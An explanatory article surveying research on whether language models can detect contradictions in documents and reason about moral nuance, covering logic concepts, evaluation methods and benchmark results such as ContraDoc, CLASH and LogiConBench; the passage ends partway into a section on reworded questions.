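# Can AI Systems Reliably Detect Contradictions and Moral Nuance in Written Arguments?

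## What counts as a contradiction, a moral distinction and a reliable judge

Language models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are AI systems trained to produce text. People now use them to look for flaws in contracts, essays and court filings, and to judge whether what a text describes was right or reasonable. Researchers have tested how well models do these tasks, at first with pairs of sentences and more recently with whole documents, legal cases and moral dilemmas.

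Philosophers disagree about whether good results would show that models have human-like capacities or only that they do shallow pattern matching. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a survey in the journal *Philosophy Compass*, covers this dispute. Someone who wants a contract checked can leave it open, but they need to know how often the model is right. Measuring that requires first deciding what counts as a right answer.

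### Arguments and their faults

An argument is a set of statements in which some, the premises, offer support to another, the conclusion. *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar definition. An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Validity concerns only the link between the statements. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but not sound, because a sound argument must also have true premises.

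People who complain that a text "doesn't add up" may have any of four faults in mind. Take a landlord's letter to a tenant.

The letter might contain a contradiction, meaning two or more statements that cannot all be true. For example, the tenant has paid the deposit in full in one paragraph but still owes half of it in another. A reader can tell from the letter alone that at least one of these statements is false, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) separates contradictories, of which exactly one is true ("she is sitting", "she is not sitting"), from contraries, which cannot both be true but may both be false ("the dog is black", "the dog is white", when the dog is brown). The difference seldom matters to someone checking a document, since either kind means that something in it is wrong.

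A false statement is a different fault from a contradiction. If the letter gives the rent as $1,500 when it is actually $1,400, the letter can still be consistent with itself, and only a reader who has the lease will notice the error.

An invalid step is a conclusion that does not follow from the premises, as in "Smoking stains ceilings. This ceiling is stained. So the tenant smoked." All three sentences may be true, but a leak could also have stained the ceiling.

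A fallacy is a pattern of argument that persuades although its premises do not support its conclusion. "Ignore her complaint about the damp, because she paid late in March" is a fallacy, since late payment has no bearing on damp. Many fallacies are invalid, but not all. Someone who begs the question uses the conclusion, reworded, as a premise. The argument is valid, because every statement follows from itself, but it gives no reason to believe the conclusion. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* treats it as a fault of knowledge rather than of logic. A checker that looked only for invalid steps would miss the fallacy.

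It is also harder to prove an argument invalid than to prove it valid. A logician can prove an argument valid by showing that it has a valid form. Failing to find such a form doesn't prove the argument invalid, because it may have a valid form that nobody has tried. For example, "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" looks like "x is F, so x is not G", which is not valid in general, but the argument becomes valid when the definition of "bachelor" is added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on argument, the philosopher Gerald Massey concluded in 1981 that the most anyone can do with a suspect argument is suspend judgment. Few editors could work to that standard, but Massey's point means that an answer key for "invalid steps" depends partly on how its author read each passage.

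Much everyday reasoning is not meant to be deductively valid. "The street is wet, so it probably rained" is a reasonable inference, but learning that a pipe had burst could overturn it. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. Many researchers now think it makes up most of human argument, though some still treat validity as the main standard. Either way, a checker that flagged every step that wasn't deductively valid would flag much of a typical newspaper column.

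### Why contradictions in ordinary language are hard

Under Aristotle's law of non-contradiction, a thing cannot both have and lack the same property at the same time and in the same respect. In ordinary prose, the reader has to work out whether the time and respect are the same.

Sometimes a contradiction depends on an unstated premise. Suppose a report places a minister at a meeting in Geneva at noon and at a dinner in Tokyo at eight that evening. The two claims look compatible until the reader considers that Tokyo is seven or eight hours ahead and that nobody can fly between them in an hour.

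Two statements can seem to contradict each other when a word has more than one sense. For example, a contract might set a notice period of ten days and later say that notice served on Monday the 1st expires on Monday the 15th. These clauses conflict if "days" means calendar days, but not if it means working days. Switching between senses can also make a bad argument seem valid. A stock example from the entry on fallacies is that the end of life is death and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. Here "end" means stopping in the first premise and purpose in the second.

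Contradiction also depends on time and scope. A company history that gives the workforce as 400 in a chapter on 2019 and as 250 in a chapter on 2024 is consistent. A laboratory report that lists some samples as contaminated and others as uncontaminated is also consistent.

An exception to a general rule can also look like a contradiction. A staff handbook might forbid employees to accept gifts and, two pages later, let them keep gifts worth less than $50. Read literally, the rules conflict, but most readers will take the second as a limit on the first. If the two rules came from separate policies written by different departments, however, the conflict might be real, and only someone who knew which policy took priority could resolve it.

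A checker misses a real conflict when it lacks the unstated premise, and reports a false one when it overlooks a word's second sense, a change of date or an exception.

### Moral nuance as a set of skills

Researchers who test moral reasoning usually break it into parts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested five skills: picking out the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, explaining why each one matters, combining them into an overall judgment, and noticing what further information would help. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) uses a similar list of four skills. The last is making a recommendation that fits how the features were weighed, and the list has no separate item for noticing missing information.

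A morally relevant fact is a feature of a situation that counts for or against an action. People generally disapprove of lying to a spouse, but not when the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. The example comes from the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, in its account of a *Nature* paper by the philosopher Joshua May with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They want testers to vary both relevant and irrelevant facts to distinguish moral competence (acceptable answers for the right reasons) from mere moral performance (acceptable answers for whatever reason). A good judge's answer should depend on whether the lie protects a surprise party, but not on the day it is told.

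Some moral distinctions concern how an outcome came about. A man who pushes his rival into a river, where he drowns, has killed him. A man who watches his rival fall in and drown, without throwing him the rope he is holding, has let him die. This is the distinction between act and omission. Another distinction is between an effect someone intends and a side effect they only foresee. A doctor may give a dying patient morphine to ease her pain, knowing that it could shorten her life, or may give the same dose in order to shorten it. Philosophers dispute how much weight these differences deserve, and some give them none. A careful reader still has to notice them, because a writer who moves from "it is wrong to kill" to "it is wrong to let die" needs to defend that step.

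The last skill is saying when a case is open, either because facts are missing or because reasonable people weigh the known facts differently. For example, nobody can tell whether a manager was right to dismiss an employee without knowing what the employee did. A judge should ask for missing facts and acknowledge reasonable disagreement. Testers have mostly neglected the ability to ask. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the moral competence of language models and found only three that tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information.

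They also object that almost every test gives the model a short, tidy case in which someone has already picked out the facts that matter, which they consider 99% of the work. This objection is strongest for AI systems that act in the world and weaker for written arguments, whose authors have always chosen what to mention. Even so, a one-sided author may bury the fact that matters most.

### Checkable answers and contested ones

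A claim about a contradiction can usually be checked. A tester can take a consistent document, insert a sentence that conflicts with another, and record its location. Once readers agree on what the statements mean, they can use logic to determine whether all of them can be true together. People do dispute answer keys, but they tend to disagree about what the statements mean, as with the notice period and the gift rules.

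Outside extreme cases, however, reasonable people often disagree about moral verdicts, the final answers to moral questions. Many testers have therefore collected human judgments and used them as the answer key. In the survey, 52 of the 69 papers compared models' verdicts with some reference standard, from crowd workers' votes to experts' opinions.

Kilov and colleagues object that predicting people's answers is not the same as reasoning well. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Snoswell and colleagues also point out that different ways of combining people's views give different results, and that the combined view may be inconsistent even when each person's views are consistent. Suppose three people consider whether Ana is bound by a promise.

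| | Did Ana promise? | Would such a promise bind her? | Is she bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | Yes | No | No |
| Dev | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ben, Carla and Dev each hold a consistent position, but the majority votes that Ana made a promise, that such a promise binds her, and that she is not bound. A model that matched an answer key based on these votes would contradict itself.

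One way around the problem is to score the reasons given for a verdict. The tester writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria such as "notes that the patient consented", and checks each answer against it. Two analyses can then reach opposite verdicts and both score well. But a rubric reflects its writer's choice of what matters, and Zhu and Lazar argue that a low score can come from ambiguous wording or thin coverage in the rubric rather than a weakness in the model. Good written reasons also don't prove that the model used them to reach its verdict, and none of the 69 surveyed papers investigated whether it did.

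Another way is to score consistency, which means giving answers that can all be true together, including the same answer to the same question reworded. If a model says keeping a lost wallet is wrong in one wording of a case and acceptable in another, one of the answers must be mistaken, so the tester can detect an error without settling which answer is right. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar uses "consistency" more narrowly, for giving the same output to the same input. He uses "robustness" for answers that stay the same after morally irrelevant changes, and "coherence" for judgments about different cases that make sense together.

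A model that called every action permissible would be consistent, so consistency alone is a low standard. Snoswell and colleagues therefore ask for verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons for them, consistency across morally similar cases, and mistakes that are at least reasonable. Only 10 of the 69 papers they reviewed checked whether verdicts were reasonable rather than whether they matched a particular reference answer.

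### Asking a model to judge

A person has a model judge a text by giving it a prompt that contains the text and an instruction. The wording of the instruction changes the task. "Do these two sentences conflict?" calls for a yes or a no. "List every contradiction in this contract" calls for a search, and "Find the contradiction" implies that there is one. "Summarise this essay" does not direct the model to look for faults.

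A simple program can mark yes-or-no answers, but longer answers have to be read, now often by a model judge, a language model used to score the answers of other models. In the benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) that Zhu and Lazar re-examined, the judge receives an answer and one criterion from the rubric, and returns yes or no. The score weights each decision by the points its criterion is worth. In a simple case, an answer that meets a three-point criterion and a one-point criterion but misses a two-point criterion earns four points out of six, or 67%.

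Cost is the main reason for using model judges. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, describe expert grading as slow and expensive, but they also find existing model judges biased, not very robust and prone to disagree with experts, particularly in specialised fields. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published by a group of national bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists scale and consistent treatment of different models as advantages of automated grading. Consistent treatment does not protect against a bias that the judge applies to every answer. Testers can look for such a bias by having experts grade a sample of the same answers, though common standards for this work are new. NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated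 Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026.

### Recall, precision and rare faults

Recall and precision measure how well a checker finds flaws. Recall is the share of real flaws that it finds, and precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real. A checker can do well on one and badly on the other, especially when flaws are rare.

Take 1,000 passages, of which 10 contain a real contradiction. A checker catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore reports 9 real contradictions, and about 50 false ones, because 5% of 990 is 49.5. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is 9 out of roughly 59, or about 15%. In general, if *p* is the share of passages with a contradiction, *r* the recall and *f* the share of sound passages wrongly flagged, then

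precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Better recall would hardly improve precision. A checker that caught all 10 contradictions, with the same rate of false alarms, would still have a precision of only 17%. For half of a checker's reports to be correct at 90% recall, its developers would have to cut false alarms from 5% of sound passages to about 0.9%.

The mix of passages in a test matters just as much. If 500 of the 1,000 passages contained contradictions, the original checker would report 450 real ones and 25 false ones, a precision of 95%. Many tests contain a far higher share of flawed items than ordinary documents do, so precision measured on them will not carry over to ordinary documents. Accuracy, the share of all passages classified correctly, can also mislead. With 10 contradictions in 1,000 passages, a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, while the checker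 would be only 95% accurate.

Whether a precision of 15% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged passages. A lawyer who reads only those passages reads about 59 instead of 1,000 and finds nine of the ten contradictions. A system that automatically rejected every flagged passage would reject about 50 sound ones.

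## Finding contradictions inside long documents

For years, researchers tested contradiction detection one pair of sentences at a time. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and labels them as entailment (if the first is true, so is the second), contradiction or neutral. For example, "All the donors are under 45" contradicts "Lisa, a donor, is 70." This format leaves out most of a proofreader's work, which is finding the two sentences to compare. *ContraDoc* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) extended the task to whole documents, where the system has to find the pair itself.

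The source documents were news articles, stories and Wikipedia pages of up to 2,200 tokens, or roughly 1,600 words. GPT-4 picked several statements in each document and wrote a contradiction of each. A program then either added the new sentence to the document or replaced the original statement with it. Replacement creates a contradiction only if the new sentence conflicts with something else in the text. The program kept only versions that passed two automatic tests of fluency, and two people checked whether each one contradicted itself. This produced 449 documents with contradictions, 178 by insertion and 271 by replacement. Another 442 documents had no planted contradiction, though some contained an altered sentence that the checkers had judged harmless.

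Li and colleagues tested four models on three tasks. In the first, the model answered yes or no to whether a document contradicted itself. GPT-4, the best of the four overall, answered yes for only 8% of the documents that did. In the second, the prompt stated that there was a contradiction and asked for the five sentences most likely to contain it. GPT-4's five included the altered sentence in 70% of documents, compared with 16% for random picks. So GPT-4 could often locate contradictions that it failed to report when asked only whether one existed. In the third task, the model answered yes or no and quoted evidence for each yes. GPT-4 flagged 39% of the documents with contradictions and quoted the altered sentence in 93% of those. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, flagged nearly every document, whether or not it contained a contradiction, and seldom quoted the right sentence.

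### Newer models on the same documents

An editor who is told only that a document contains a contradiction still has to find it. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, therefore used three measures to score the sentences a model quotes. An evidence hit means the quotes include every sentence in the answer key. A model could score perfectly on this by quoting the entire document, so evidence precision measures the share of quoted sentences that are in the key. Evidence recall gives partial credit by measuring the share of the key that the model quotes.

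GPT-4o, a 2024 model, flagged 76.3% of the flawed ContraDoc documents and quoted the altered sentence in 70.3% of those. A model that answers "no" quotes nothing, so GPT-4o quoted the altered sentence in 53.6% of all flawed documents. Its evidence precision was 27%, which understates its performance because models must quote the mutually contradictory sentences, while the answer key lists only the altered one. A perfect answer that quoted both sides would score 50%.

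Tan and colleagues tried to raise the hit rate with a procedure they call redact-and-retry. A program deletes the sentences the model has quoted and prompts the model again, until it finds nothing more. This raised GPT-4o's hit rate to 63%, but it also raised the average number of quoted sentences from 2.1 to 6.4. When the model then re-read its quotes and kept only those it still labeled inconsistent, the hit rate was 57% with an average of 2.3 quoted sentences, a small gain over prompting once.

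The researchers also joined flawed documents in pairs, so each new document contained two altered sentences. In one test, GPT-4o read each document several times, and the researchers pooled the sentences it quoted. On average, the pool included 39% of the altered sentences, but it included both in only 5% of documents. In most documents, GPT-4o caught one contradiction and missed the other. A document may therefore still contain a contradiction after someone fixes the one a model reported.

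*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) reports the newest result on ContraDoc. GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, flagged 69% of the flawed documents and 13% of the sound ones.

| Model and instruction | Flawed documents flagged | Sound documents flagged | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, verdict and quotes | 39% | 5% | Li and colleagues |
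| GPT-4o, verdict and quotes | 76% | 40% | Tan and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, same, then a review of its own answer | 67% | 14% | Tan and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Sol, verdict and probability only | 69% | 13% | Liu and colleagues |

GPT-6 Sol did about as well as GPT-4o did with a second look. The comparison is unfair to GPT-6 Sol, because Liu and colleagues didn't ask it for an explanation or quotes, and it might do better if it could write out its reasoning first. Its false-alarm rate of 13% is too high for routine screening. If one document in a hundred contained a contradiction, only about 5% of the documents it flagged would contain one. The model's stated confidence would not help much in separating real contradictions from false alarms. Across the five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Sol gave 69% of its wrong answers a probability of at least 90%.

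### What makes a contradiction hard to find

GPT-6 Sol caught 93% of the contradictions made by inserting a sentence but only 53% of those made by replacing one. An inserted sentence directly contradicts another sentence in the text. One ContraDoc document, for example, describes a novel as the result of a promise to a dying man and later as the result of a bet between two friends. Replacing a sentence removes the original statement, so any remaining conflict is usually implicit. If an editor changes the year a bridge opened from 1932 to 1952, a reader can detect the error only by connecting the new date with another detail in the text, such as soldiers crossing the bridge in 1944.

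Some of these misses may be errors in the answer key. The people who checked the documents saw the suspect sentences highlighted, and a sentence can look inconsistent to someone told where to look. But the gap is too wide for such errors to explain all of it, and the three cheaper models for which Liu and colleagues report the same breakdown also did far worse on replacements.

Detection also depends on the kind of conflict. GPT-6 Sol found 90% of contradictions involving a negation or a number, but only 40% of those involving someone's feelings or point of view. GPT-4 had shown a similar pattern three years earlier. This may be partly because emotional conflicts are less clear-cut. Li and colleagues give the example of a rescue team that searches for a boy "worriedly" in one version and "happily" in the other. The combination is odd, but people do have mixed feelings, so a cautious checker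 might not flag it.

In the task with five guesses, GPT-4 found 89% of contradictions whose two sides were more than four sentences apart, 63% of closer ones and only 51% of those within a single sentence. Li and colleagues had expected contradictions to be harder to find when the two sides were farther apart. They suspect the type of conflict explains the result, since the easy types were not spread evenly over the distances. All the documents were short, so the result is weak evidence about statements 50 pages apart.

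To test length separately, Sileo (2026), in *Logic Haystacks*, generated texts in simplified English that a computer can translate into logic. A small example has the premises "Everyone who is happy is rich", "Mary is happy" and "Nina is rich", and the claim "Mary is not rich". The model has to name the premises that together contradict the claim, here the first two. Sileo used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to ensure that the premises never contradicted one another and that every sentence in the answer was necessary. He then placed the same kinds of problem among 8 to 2,048 sentences. The filler sentences reused the same names and properties, so a model could not rule them out as off-topic.

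Earlier tests of long inputs had mostly padded the relevant sentences with unrelated text, such as essays by the investor Paul Graham. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini did much better with that padding than with Sileo's look-alike sentences. With the look-alikes, their performance was already breaking down at 128 sentences. When the contradiction depended on two premises, none scored above 20% at 1,024 sentences. Their wrong answers often shared words with the right ones without contradicting the claim. Hiding the claim among the premises made the task much harder, even with the essays as padding.

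These scores probably understate what current models can do, because they come from 2024 models that were prompted to answer without explanation. The comparison between the two kinds of filler is more likely to hold for newer models. A contract resembles Sileo's look-alike text far more than it resembles a few clauses scattered through essays, because the same parties, dates and duties recur throughout.

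### Searching a whole collection

Many conflicts lie between documents, such as two policies that set different deadlines for the same form. A thorough checker would compare every statement with every other, which means *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs for *n* statements. That is 4,950 pairs for 100 statements and 1,539,135 for 1,755. Doubling the number of statements roughly quadruples the work and also multiplies the false alarms. A checker that wrongly flagged one compatible pair in a thousand would produce about 1,500 false reports from those 1,755 statements.

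In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) built a small test of this kind. They had a language model write 50 legal documents for a fictional aerospace company and include contradictions, some within a document and some between two. The six types of contradiction involved dates, numbers, authority, procedure, policy reversals and differences in how specific a rule is. To find them, a program paired each sentence with the five most similar ones, and a natural language inference model and GPT-4o then judged the pairs.

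GPT-4o did reasonably well within documents, where 74% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions, but across documents the figure was only 32%. The inference model, which saw only the two sentences, did worse, with 37% within documents and 16% across them. Combining the two models, with the more confident one settling disagreements, raised precision across documents to 66% but lowered recall from GPT-4o's 88% to 76.5%. The recall figures are somewhat inflated, because a contradiction counted as missed only if someone had planted it or a detector had flagged it.

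Even the combined system flagged compatible statements as contradictory. In one document, summaries were to go to the other side's lawyers automatically "upon submission", and a separate passage required two people to approve them before submission. Human annotators saw no conflict, since the approval comes first.

A larger system, *CLASH* (2026), by As Sami, Tang and colleagues, searches collections of workplace policies for contradictions in two stages. Rules are not true or false in the way that reports are, so *CLASH* counts two clauses as contradictory when some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. Strictly, this definition excludes pairs in which one clause permits what the other forbids, because an employee can comply with both by abstaining. *CLASH* includes such pairs anyway, as most readers would.

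The first stage narrows the search. A program splits the policies into clauses, and a model adds a sentence to each one explaining what it does and whom it covers. For example, "The supervisor shall approve all requests" is unclear on its own, but the added sentence might explain that the requests are for vacation leave. Another program converts each expanded clause into a list of 768 numbers, so that clauses with similar meanings get similar lists. For each clause, it then retrieves the 50 clauses with the most similar lists.

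Similarity alone tends to favour clauses that agree, so a model also writes an imaginary clause that contradicts each original. If the original forbids leave in an employee's last two weeks, the imaginary one permits it. The system ranks the original's 50 neighbours by their average similarity to the two clauses and keeps the top 25. In a collection of 100 local government documents with 1,755 clauses, this cut more than 1.5 million possible pairs to about 31,000. GPT-5 mini then screened these pairs, with instructions to keep any doubtful case, and kept 490. Those included 92 of the 100 contradictions that the researchers had planted.

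In the second stage, a stronger model judges each remaining pair again, this time with the five clauses on either side of each statement. These clauses often show that an apparent contradiction isn't one, because the next line gives an exception to a general rule, or because one rule is for faculty and the other for staff. Without the surrounding clauses, GPT-5.1 found 81 of the 100 planted contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. With them, it found 76 and raised 5. On a university's regulations, which contained 50 planted contradictions, it found 43 with or without the surrounding clauses, but including them reduced false alarms from 29 to 6. Giving the model search tools or having several models debate each pair did not improve on these results.

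Most of the contradictions that GPT-5.1 missed in the government documents had reached the second stage, where it rejected 16 real ones, usually because it decided that the two clauses governed different situations. Caution helps a model remove false alarms, but it can also lead the model to reject real contradictions. Contradictions between documents were the hardest to find. The models that As Sami and colleagues tried as second-stage judges found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within a single government document, but only 55% to 59% of those across documents.

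Two details make CLASH look better than it might perform in an office. First, the false-alarm counts leave out flagged pairs in which one clause closely matches a planted one, because the researchers attribute the confusion to the planting itself. In the government collection, this group included 184 of the 490 first-stage candidates. Second, the researchers compared CLASH with giving a model a whole document and asking for its contradictions. That method found over 90% of them, but fewer than 14% of its reports were right. The comparison used Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick, not GPT-5.1, so it does not show how well the strongest models would do without the two stages.

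Speed is a stronger reason to narrow the search. GPT-5.1 took 73 seconds to judge the 490 pairs, and at that rate all 1.5 million would take over two and a half days. Even checking every pair would miss any conflict that appears only when three or more statements are read together.

### Planted contradictions and real ones

Nearly all of these scores depend on contradictions that researchers planted, because they then know where each one is. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicts in regulations, in which 87% of the conflicts were synthetic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic insertions do not always resemble human mistakes. In LegalWiz, the instructions to the model required each contradiction to be "hard and direct" and banned words such as "however", "may" and "sometimes". Real drafters use those words constantly, and a checker has to work out whether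 they remove a conflict or only make it harder to see.

Models still miss many contradictions planted by specialists, which should be closer to real ones. Experts inserted inconsistencies by hand into long technical documents for *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026), and GPT-5, the best model tested, found 64% of them. Experienced lawyers wrote contracts for *ContractScrub*, a 2026 benchmark, with inconsistent language, wrong cross-references and misused defined terms. Only one leading model had an average recall above 60%.

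Wikipedia contains naturally occurring contradictions. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from the English edition. Their system, CLAIRE, searched the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements and flagged 44 of the facts, of which people confirmed 23. This gives an estimate that 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia contradict something elsewhere in it, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. The true share is probably higher, since CLAIRE will have missed some contradictions.

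The researchers then assembled a larger set of real contradictions from Wikipedia's more important articles. Of these, 55% involved numbers, and in 42% of those the numbers differed by just one, often in a year. Only 65 of ContraDoc's 449 flawed documents have a conflict over numbers. Models find such conflicts easily inside a short document, so ContraDoc may be harder than real text in that respect. But conflicting Wikipedia statements can be in different articles, and the checker then has to find the other article. Semnani and colleagues had automated systems score how likely each fact was to be inconsistent. The best system ranked a contradicted fact above a consistent one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

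CLASH also found real conflicts, though few, when Sami and colleagues ran it on 27 volumes of US Defense Department personnel policy, about 750 pages. After four models had voted and the researchers had read the sources, two of the 30 candidates were confirmed as contradictions. One volume puts people on a re-employment list ahead of military spouses in hiring, while another requires managers to choose a spouse who is among the best qualified.

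They confirmed three more in the university's regulations, though one is debatable. One regulation says that employees without permanent status can be dismissed and have no right to file a grievance, while another lets them file one if the university misapplies a regulation. A lawyer might read the second as a narrow exception to the first, like the handbook that forbids gifts but allows small ones. Even if all five count, the yield shows how much people still have to check, although GPT-5.1 had raised only 11 counted false alarms across the two policy collections with planted contradictions.

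### How well people do

Li and colleagues cite psychological studies from the early 1990s, by Otero and Kintsch and by Graesser and McMahen, which found that people also struggle to notice contradictions in unfamiliar informative texts, especially when the conflicting statements are far apart.

For comparison, people read 150 ContraDoc documents, half of which contained a contradiction, with one reader per document. The readers flagged 36% of the documents with contradictions and 13% of those without. They pointed to the right sentence for 20 of the 75 contradictions, while GPT-4 did so for 26, a difference too small to show that GPT-4 was better. GPT-6 Sol had a much larger lead over the readers. On the full set, it flagged 69% of the documents with contradictions at the same false alarm rate as the readers, though it did not have to show where the contradiction was.

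People are much better at recognizing contradictions when someone has already found the two statements for them. Reviewers who rated the LegalWiz documents for fluency and realism noticed the planted contradiction in only 43% of cases. When annotators saw candidate pairs with their surrounding text, they agreed with one another about 95% of the time on whether the two statements conflicted.

That difference suggests having software search for possible contradictions and people judge them, as Semnani and colleagues designed CLAIRE to do. They tested it with eight experienced Wikipedia editors. Each spent half an hour checking one article with a browser extension that highlighted suspect claims and linked to the conflicting passages, and half an hour checking another with any search engine or chatbot they liked. The editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the extension. The researchers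 had picked articles they knew contained several, so the gain on an ordinary article could well be smaller.

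## Keeping track of logically related statements

Some contradictions appear only when three or more statements are considered together. Any two of the statements "Ana arrived before Ben", "Ben arrived before Carla" and "Carla arrived before Ana" can be true together, but not all three. To notice the problem, a reader has to keep track of what each statement rules out. Researchers test this skill separately from searching long documents, using a few statements whose logical relations a computer can work out.

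### Which combinations are possible?

*LogiConBench* (Chen et al., 2026) generates such problems automatically. Its program starts from a simple statement *p*, such as "the shop is open", and builds a network around it. It adds the negation (not *p*), combines *p* with another statement *q* (*p* and *q*; *p* or *q*), and expands each new statement the same way. Links in the network record how the statements are related. "*p* and *q*" implies *p*, and *p* implies "*p* or *q*", while *p* and "not *p*" must have opposite truth values.

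The program then picks two to five statements that are close together in the network and finds a short path of links connecting them. It tries every combination of "true" and "false" for the statements on the path and discards any that violate a link. An implication, for example, rules out only the combination in which the first statement is true and the second false. The remaining combinations form the answer key.

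Finally, templates turn the formulas into English. Simple statements use random dictionary words in patterns such as "The [noun] is [adjective]". "*A* and *B*" becomes "First, *A*. Second, *B*", and a negated formula begins "It is not the case that the following holds". The resulting text is stilted, but its logical structure is nearly unambiguous.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with three formulas, which in plainer English could stand for these statements:

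- A: The shop is open or the lights are off.
- B: The shop is open.
- C: The owner is ill and the shop is not open.

Each statement can be true or false, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments.

| A | B | C | Consistent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | No | B and C disagree about the shop |
| True | True | False | Yes | The shop is open |
| True | False | True | Yes | Shop closed, lights off, owner ill |
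| True | False | False | Yes | Shop closed, lights off, owner well |
| False | True | True | No | B and C disagree about the shop |
| False | True | False | No | If the shop is open, A is true |
| False | False | True | Yes | Shop closed, lights on, owner ill |
| False | False | False | Yes | Shop closed, lights on, owner well |

The task is easy to get wrong. In the version of their paper submitted for review, Chen and colleagues misclassified two of the eight rows in their own solution to this example. They accepted the sixth row, where B is true and A is false, and rejected the fourth.

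### Judging one combination and listing them all

*LogiConBench* has three tasks, two of which are judging and listing. In the judging task, the model receives the statements and one row of the table, and answers whether that row leads to a contradiction. In the listing task, it receives only the statements and must list every consistent row. An answer counts as exactly correct only if it includes all of those rows and no others.

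In the writing task, the tester divides a set of simple facts into two to five groups, and the model writes ten compound statements about each group. A program then checks every combination of one statement from each group to see whether the statements are all true given the facts. xAI's Grok 4 Fast produced compatible combinations 84% of the time with two groups and 43% with five.

Listing is harder than judging because the model has to get every row right and leave nothing out, and each extra statement doubles the number of rows. *SATBench*, a set of logic puzzles from 2025, shows how hard such an exhaustive search can be. Finding one solution proves that a puzzle's conditions are compatible, but proving them incompatible means ruling out every possibility. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 65% on hard puzzles with incompatible conditions, where guessing would score 50%.

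Chen and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025. The models did best when the prompt included three solved examples with their reasoning. With that prompt, they averaged 68% on the judging task, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 84% and 96%, depending on the number of statements, while GPT-4o scored below 50% for every number of statements. Claude 3.5 Haiku called almost everything consistent. With five statements, it correctly judged 97% of the consistent rows and 4% of the inconsistent ones.

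GPT-5 did best on the listing task, with an average of 34% of its lists exactly correct. Grok 4 Fast came second with about 12%, a score that was low partly because it often didn't follow the required answer format. Most of the other models rarely produced a correct list. The next table compares GPT-5's lists with the results expected from its judging scores if it judged each row separately and its errors were independent.

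| Statements | Rows | Single rows judged correctly | Correct lists predicted | Correct lists found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 93.2% | 75% | 41.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 92.4% | 53% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 93.0% | 31% | 29.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 89.7% | 3% | 15.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that listing exposes a deeper weakness in systematic search. But for three and four statements, GPT-5's lists were about as good as its single judgments predict, so an error rate of 7% or 8% per row is enough to explain those results. The two-statement problems are harder to explain, because GPT-5 did far worse on them than predicted even though they have only four rows.

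One possible explanation is a flaw in the answer key. As *LogiConBench* describes it, the program checks only the links along the path, and each link relates only two statements. Suppose the two statements are "The shop is open or the lights are off" and "The shop is not open and the lights are off." The first cannot be false while the second is true, because the second is true only if the lights are off, which makes the first true as well. But the path between them runs through "the shop is open" and its negation, so the program never compares their claims about the lights. It would mark the impossible row as consistent, and a model that correctly rejected it would lose the point. Such overlaps should be common, because the program draws its simple statements from a list of only eight.

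The scores fit this explanation. With five statements, GPT-5 agreed with the key on 99.8% of the rows marked inconsistent but only 79.6% of those marked consistent. For Grok 4 Fast, the figures were 100% and 79.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to a bias in the models toward reporting inconsistency. That is possible, but a key that marked impossible rows as consistent would produce the same pattern. The review version also reports accuracies above 100% for a harder form of the judging task. The 34% probably understates what GPT-5 could do and should not be taken as a precise measurement.

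The statements' unnatural English does not seem to be the main problem. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite them in a more natural style, the larger models did almost as well as before, though the smaller ones did worse. Shorter chains of logic did help, raising GPT-5's average to 58%.

### The same question in other words

A model can also contradict itself by answering two versions of the same question differently. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of logic questions, each with a base question and four rewordings. The model had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". Logic determines the right answer to each version, which is seldom possible for reworded moral dilemmas.

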